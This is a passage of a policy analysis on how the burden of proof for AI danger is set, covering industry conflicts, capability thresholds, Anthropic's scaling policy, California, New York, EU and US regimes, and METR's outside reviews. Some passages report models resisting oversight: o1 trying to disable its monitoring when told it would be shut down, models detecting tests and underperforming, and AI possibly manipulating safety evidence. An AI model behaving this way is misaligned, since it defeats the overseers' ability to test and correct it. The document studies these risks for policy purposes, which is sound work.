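SB 1047 contained both kinds of provision. Lofgren and Eshoo supported its public reporting and whistleblower protections, which match items on the list of 15, but objected to its main restrictions. Opponents and supporters therefore agreed on more than one would expect from their letters, but Newsom could only sign or veto the whole bill. California enacted a narrower transparency law a year later.

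### The undisclosed industry ties

Casper and colleagues also alleged that the 2024 article hid conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, but the article listed only their academic affiliations. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research. Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the authors added a note to their website saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article gave only their personal views. The note did not name the people or the companies. The 2025 article in Science disclosed such ties, including Li's and Stoica's companies and another author's part-time job at Meta.

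The criticism of the original article was fair, because a legislator might read a call for strong evidence differently after learning that a Meta executive had signed it. But the ties do not refute the article's argument. Most of its authors were not among the five, and it recommended transparency requirements that the companies would have had to meet. Casper and colleagues evidently did not think the whole group was acting in bad faith, since they thanked two of its members, Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

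### How far the tobacco comparison goes

To show how calls for evidence can serve industry, Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the source of three quotations. One is from a doctor who testified about smoking in 1965, one from a skeptic of climate action in 1990, and one from the House Democrats' letter to Newsom.

They do sound alike, but people with good reasons to wait use the same words as people with bad ones. The Democrats' quotation includes a claim that current evidence did not justify a precaution. Lofgren had made nearly the same claim in her letter to Wiener about models that developers release for anyone to download. She supported it with a Commerce Department review that had just recommended monitoring such models rather than restricting them. She may have been wrong, but citing a government study is not the same as manufacturing doubt.

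In June 2025, the experts Newsom had asked for advice made a more careful comparison in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), cautioning that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco or oil companies. Li led the project with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute.

Tobacco companies denied a harm that was already happening. By the 1950s, scientists outside the industry had counted lung cancer deaths among smokers, and the companies publicly stressed uncertainty even though their own research confirmed the danger. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, has not occurred, so there are no victims to count. The leading AI companies also publicize future dangers, and many have published plans for dealing with them. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) offers the cynical explanation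 that executives who stress the risks present themselves as the only people able to manage them, which could give them more influence over their own regulation.

The oil industry is a closer parallel in one respect, because the harm it discussed was mostly in the future. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association that later sued over benzene, commissioned a 1968 report that linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Yet in 1980 the institute published a booklet playing down the risk, six months after an engineer told its task force that warming could halt world economic growth. Exxon's researchers also predicted global warming fairly accurately. The case shows that a forecast can be good evidence before any damage appears. But academic scientists were making similar forecasts from well-understood physics, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether large-scale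 harm is months or decades away.

The comparison with tobacco holds up best on control of the data. Outsiders could at least study smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, but they can't test an AI model before release unless its developer lets them. The California experts cite a 2024 index of how much developers disclosed, in which the average score was 31 percent for measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for effects after release. A company can warn the public about AI in general while withholding the results others need to check how dangerous its own model is.

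The experts also consider the internet, where delay did harm even though no one was deceived. Researchers were writing about the weak security of operating systems by 1976. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines online, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By the time the network became commercial, its insecure design was hard to change. The experts' examples of successful regulation include seat belts, which Volvo introduced in their modern form in 1959 and the US government required in new cars from 1968. By an official estimate, seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year.

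These cases are poor evidence of how often early warnings prove right, because in each the warning was right or the regulation worked. Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef gives weaker support for acting early, since later studies did not establish that the residues harm people. The cases are better evidence about what to do under uncertainty. The California experts concluded that governments should rely on developers' expertise but have outsiders verify their claims. They recommended many of the same measures as Casper and colleagues, including independent testing, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents.

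### What models have shown since the veto

The claim that catastrophic risks were hypothetical described the evidence in 2024, which changed quickly. The California experts listed developers' reports from the following months. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its latest system as medium risk for weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for the ability to act without human oversight. Google found that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in their field, and the company expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats.

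In May 2025, less than eight months after the veto, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could help someone with basic technical training make such weapons, though it had not established this. Anthropic thus put the burden on proving safety, as OSHA had done with carcinogens until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1980. Lofgren had wanted lawmakers to have evidence of danger before imposing similar duties.

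Tests have also found models behaving deceptively. When testers led OpenAI's o1 model to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. Other studies found that models can often detect when they are being tested. Researchers set up these situations deliberately, and the California experts thought none of the cases was likely to show an immediate risk. But if a model behaves better during a test, the results will understate the danger, which weakens the case for waiting until tests prove it.

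Models have advanced well beyond the ones the California experts described. Their report listed programming projects lasting several days among the things models could not do alone. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The argument that dangerous capabilities are speculative was reasonable in August 2024, but it is much weaker now.

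Someone who gets good advice on growing a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to cause harm, so Lofgren and Eshoo's proposal to control the physical supplies still makes sense. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own tests, so Hiscott's suspicion about their motives applies to it. But three competitors reported rising risks within a few months of one another, and two of those reports concerned biological or similar weapons. This evidence is strong enough to justify requiring tests and independent checks of the results. Whether it justifies restricting a particular model depends on how much that model adds to what people could do without it.

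### The missing judge

Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI scientists have no established process for reaching agreement on questions that matter to policy. Medicine has a standard system for grading evidence, and climate science has the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors negotiate their conclusions and record their disagreements. In AI, 96 experts have written an international report on safety, but its main purpose is to summarize the research.

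Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organize the search for agreement, starting with small trials modeled on the climate panel. He acknowledged that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry, which has an interest in the outcome. He thought conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That comparison is optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to a colleague, but nearly all prominent AI researchers have some connection to the industry. A 2020 study that Hiscott cites found that 88 percent of the AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one.

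Even an independent body could settle only part of the dispute. Scientists could agree on how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, or at least on how uncertain they are. Someone would still have to choose how likely the danger must be before the state restricts the model, and Weinberg would have left that choice about acceptable risk to politics.

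## AI capability thresholds: who decides that a model has crossed the line

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without saying what evidence of danger would be enough. Some AI companies had already tried to answer that question for themselves by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in an AI model that trigger safeguards, reporting or a halt. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first company to publish a policy built on such thresholds. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, usually called safety frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on them.

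### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A company first names an ability it fears. For Anthropic in 2025, one such ability was significantly helping people with a basic science education make or use a biological weapon. The company then chooses capability evaluations, tests meant to show whether a model has the ability. Some are quick, such as question sets on virology, and others are slow, such as trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. Next the company sets a trigger, the result at which it will treat the threshold as crossed. Finally, it attaches safeguards to the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

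Someone has to decide how much help counts as "significant", and biology does not settle that. Even after the company picks a number, a test may not show which side of it the model is on. Suppose 80 volunteers with science degrees attempt a harmless laboratory procedure that takes the same skills as part of making a weapon. Forty may use the internet, and forty may also use the model. Eight people in the first group succeed (20 percent) and twelve in the second (30 percent). With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 points lower to 29 points higher, so the model may be useless to a novice or may more than double a novice's chances. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 20 to 30 percent, the company would need about 290 people in each group.

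Anthropic (2026) described this trouble with real tests in a February post on its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone could not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It resembles the range in the veltrane example where whoever carried the burden of proof lost.

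### Counting computation instead

Some laws use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses a "systemic risk". Developers can work out the figure before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in 100 days, which is above the European threshold and just below the Californian one. An inspector could check a developer's figure against chip purchases and electricity bills.

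The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, which was Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Training methods also improve. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which they become three times as efficient in a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, so a model with the same abilities would fall below both legal thresholds.

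California and the EU use computing thresholds mainly to choose which developers must answer questions. That is a sensible use, but a computing threshold is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe.

### The May 2025 decision

Anthropic faced an inconclusive result when it released Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Under that policy, Anthropic could release a model if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stricter safeguards, or if it had passed the threshold and those safeguards were in place.

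Anthropic's previous model had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons but was well below the threshold. The company therefore decided to prepare the stricter protections, called level 3, for its next top model before anyone knew whether that model would need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on several of the tests, and that some outside testers found it performed differently from any model they had tried. The company could not rule out that the model had crossed the line, so it turned the protections on.

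The policy thus placed the burden of proof on the company, which had to apply safeguards unless it could show that the model was far from the threshold.

The precaution also cost Anthropic fairly little. The main safeguard was separate AI models that watch conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They wrongly stop some legitimate requests and use some extra computing power, but Anthropic could still sell the product. If the policy had required it to withhold the model until it finished a conclusive trial, acting on the same uncertainty would have cost far more. The decision is therefore good evidence that a company will act on an inconclusive test when safeguards are ready, but little evidence of what it would do if the only adequate safeguard were to stop.

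In August 2026 the company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not covered its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which reduces the danger, but for eleven months no one outside the company could have known about the gap.

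*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, but released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 without a public definition of level 4. Anthropic stated that the model did not need level 4. A spokesperson replied to the criticism that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. A regulator that wanted to drop such a commitment would usually have to propose the change and respond to public comments.

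### What the later policies changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. It explained that thresholds had led its own staff to build better filters but had failed to persuade others. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but it admitted that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". An ambiguous test was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards to its own model, because it had put the burden of proof on itself, but not enough to persuade governments, which put that burden on whoever wanted a rule.

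Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping its models' risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit it to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development.

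The 2025 decision still applies to help for novices, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the level 3 protections. The difference appears at the next biological threshold, which concerns models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even such teams could not reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. For its own models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as level 3 to more kinds of request. If a test of that ability were inconclusive today, the policy would not require Anthropic to meet the stricter standard it recommends for the industry or to wait.

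Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Whether it delays therefore depends partly on its competitors' progress, which Anthropic must also judge.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand an outside review. Mowshowitz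 (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power on the August report.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and cited other costly choices, including strict biological filters. Amodei also said the company had seen concerning results in trials of biological help and had blocked possible misuse attempts. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

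That defense is partly fair, since a promise nobody will keep protects nobody. But the threshold was written in advance to bind the company when crossing it became expensive. Anthropic loosened the commitment before it reached the higher levels, when it expected them to be hard to meet. A safety framework that its author can amend is closer to a statement of current intentions than to a law.

### What the laws add

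California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed the veto, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. It lets developers set the capability thresholds. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing their thresholds, tests and safeguards, and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

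After an inconclusive biological test, California would therefore ask whether the company had followed its own framework. The state can enforce safeguards if the framework promises them whenever the company cannot rule out the danger, but it has little to enforce if the framework promises only to consider the results. Companies can choose their wording with this in mind. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin calls weaker than the company's main policy because it contains no binding commitments on internal use of models.

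New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, as they did with asbestos. Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the ban with publication requirements similar to California's. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The company would still be the first to interpret an inconclusive test.

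Under the EU's law, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the developer must make that case and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, regardless of the model's result on any single test of biological knowledge.

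A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories write their own risk levels and decide what is acceptable, but they promise to include a safety margin for uncertainty, to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. With such a margin, an inconclusive trial should count against release. If the Commission disagrees with a company's assessment, it can run its own evaluation, order changes or restrict the model. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review these fines.

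In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology abroad or to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

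Nobody outside the administration can say what would follow an inconclusive biological test under this arrangement. Officials could allow the release, ask for a delay or order the model withdrawn. Commerce forced a withdrawal with one decision, while OSHA needed nine years to restore a benzene limit. Commerce could act quickly partly because officials did not have to meet a published standard of proof. The 2018 export control statute also exempts such decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a company that thinks officials misread the evidence has few ways to make them defend their decision.

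| Regime | Who sets the line | Who tests | Who judges the result | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The company | The company, with invited outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, as in any company |
| California, SB 53 | The company, within the law's definition of catastrophe | The company | The company | Attorney general and courts, if the company breaks its own framework |
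| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The company | The company | The company | State officials and courts, on similar grounds |
| EU AI Act and code | The law for computation, the company for abilities | The company, usually with independent evaluators | The company first | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
| US framework and export controls | Federal officials, on undisclosed criteria | The company, and the government if given access | Federal officials | The president, and courts in few cases |

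### Outside assessors

In most of these regimes the developer makes the first judgment and often the only one, so it matters a great deal whether anyone else can see the evidence. Anthropic's policy lists four main reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company says it will disclose each redaction and, where it can, briefly justify it. Reviewers in the formal review process see almost everything.

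METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried acting as an outside judge under several different arrangements. For one model released in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could edit.

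A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their users' or makers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing examples that are not public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

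When a court finds that an agency has supported a defensible conclusion with inadequate reasoning, it can send the rule back, as the Supreme Court did with benzene. METR's finding had no such effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved the report two months before, and the policy did not require them to reconsider. A review can still lead to changes in a report. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

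On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced more generous terms, giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. It gave up its veto but kept the right to require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who report to an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, METR can only publish its findings.

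METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors go faster. That worry is legitimate but odd for a safety review, because the facts that would best show the public how fast AI is advancing would also help others advance it.

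The confidential reanalysis of the six-city air pollution study involved a similar bargain. Unlike the reviewers in that case, METR depends on one company's continued willingness to grant access, even when it works unpaid.

A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic's own judgment matters because the policy requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one or if two conditions are both met: Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the main threshold for automated AI research, and the company's leaders, board or trustees judge the public report significantly redacted.

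One way to cross that main threshold is for AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, with automation a plausible cause. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the new findings as showing that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, which is a different measure. Last year's pace may already have included help from AI, which would put the company further past the line. But faster development may not make abilities grow twice as fast, which would leave the company short of it. Because the two measures are so close, whoever chooses between them largely decides whether the policy requires a review that the Trust has not requested.

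In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, will work inside the company on agreed subjects. They will publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of the METR reviews described here examined Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI evaluations in general have borrowed the authority of technical standards, which experts in a field agree on through a recognized body. They write that this moves authority from regulators to evaluations and from specialists in the subject to specialists in AI. The second point applies less fully to Anthropic's 2025 decision, since the company says it consulted biosecurity experts at Deloitte and the nonprofit SecureBio. Those experts helped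 describe the threat, but Anthropic decided whether the model had reached the threshold.

### Why the tests can mislead

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, some of its evaluations in 2024 omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though the company judged the resulting error small (Anthropic 2026). Taking the best of several answers can matter a great deal. If a model gets a hard step right one time in ten, a tester who asks once will probably record a failure, but one who asks ten times and can recognize the right answer will get it about 65 percent of the time. A novice may not recognize it, so the proper number of attempts depends on whom the test is meant to represent.

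Models can also often detect tests, as the California experts noted. If a model then answers more cautiously or performs worse on purpose, its score is no longer an upper limit on what a determined user could get it to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Its policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind such assessments, analysts must consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

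Both problems make a model look safer than it is. Errors in the opposite direction come mostly from reading too much into a high score. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, on which even people with doctorates average 65 percent. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but does not establish general scientific reasoning. By the same logic, outscoring virologists on a written test shows that a model knows virology, but not that it can coach a beginner through months of failed experiments. Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to state what claim each test supports before a model is used in critical areas, and they warn that the EU's law already relies partly on benchmarks.

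A model can also exceed what the available tests can measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged, from other evidence such as the trend across earlier models, that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had written in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

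Testing errors affect the two sides of a dispute differently. A strong result from a well-designed trial is hard to explain away, while a weak result can have several explanations, some innocent and some not. Where a regulator must prove danger before it acts, sloppy testing helps the developer, who has little reason to spend money on a better test. Where the developer must rule danger out, it has a strong reason to improve the test, but also a reason to prefer tests that its model reliably fails. Shifting the burden of proof would therefore improve the evidence only if someone other than the developer helped choose the tests.

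### Reversing the burden

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Whoever wants to build it would have to produce the evidence, and the standard of proof would be very high. A milder form of this rule already applies to new medicines, which manufacturers must show to be safe and effective before selling them.

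Anthropic's policy recommends a more moderate reversal of the burden of proof for the whole industry, under which developers of dangerous models would have to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The company thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must do this and whether their arguments are adequate, though no third party yet makes these decisions for Anthropic itself.

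One objection to the October 2025 statement is that the consensus it requires may never come. Drug companies can test a medicine on a few hundred people before millions take it, but a system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything may not allow a small trial. Scientists would then have to extrapolate from weaker systems, as toxicologists extrapolate from heavily dosed rats. Weinberg would probably have called the safety of such a system a trans-scientific question. Supporters can answer that this is a reason for the ban. If nobody can show that building the system is safe, and the step could be irreversible, they would rather lose the benefits for a time than find out by trying. How strong that reply is depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about this.

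The statement also does not name anyone to declare that a consensus exists, which leaves room for disagreement. In EPA's formaldehyde dispute, each side could cite an expert panel. A government that wanted the ban lifted could appoint scientists who agreed, and one that wanted to keep it could point to any respected dissenter. The second condition, public support, is easier to defend because it leaves the question of acceptable risk to the public.

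Critics also object that a ban would forfeit medical and scientific advances. The statement exempts most of today's AI, which greatly reduces this loss, but a ban would still have to define which systems are exempt. The institute describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A developer could confirm that a system meets this description only after building it, so an enforceable ban would have to apply earlier, when a system showed some sign of getting close. That sign would be either a capability threshold, which would rely on the same inconclusive tests, or an amount of computation.

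Computation may be the better threshold, although it is a rough guide to danger. Anthropic's reason for refusing to act alone is that others would carry on, and a treaty would have the same problem unless each country could check that the others were complying. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use without settling disputes about what a model can do. The limit would have to fall as training methods improved, and a limit low enough to be safe would eventually cover projects that nobody considers dangerous.
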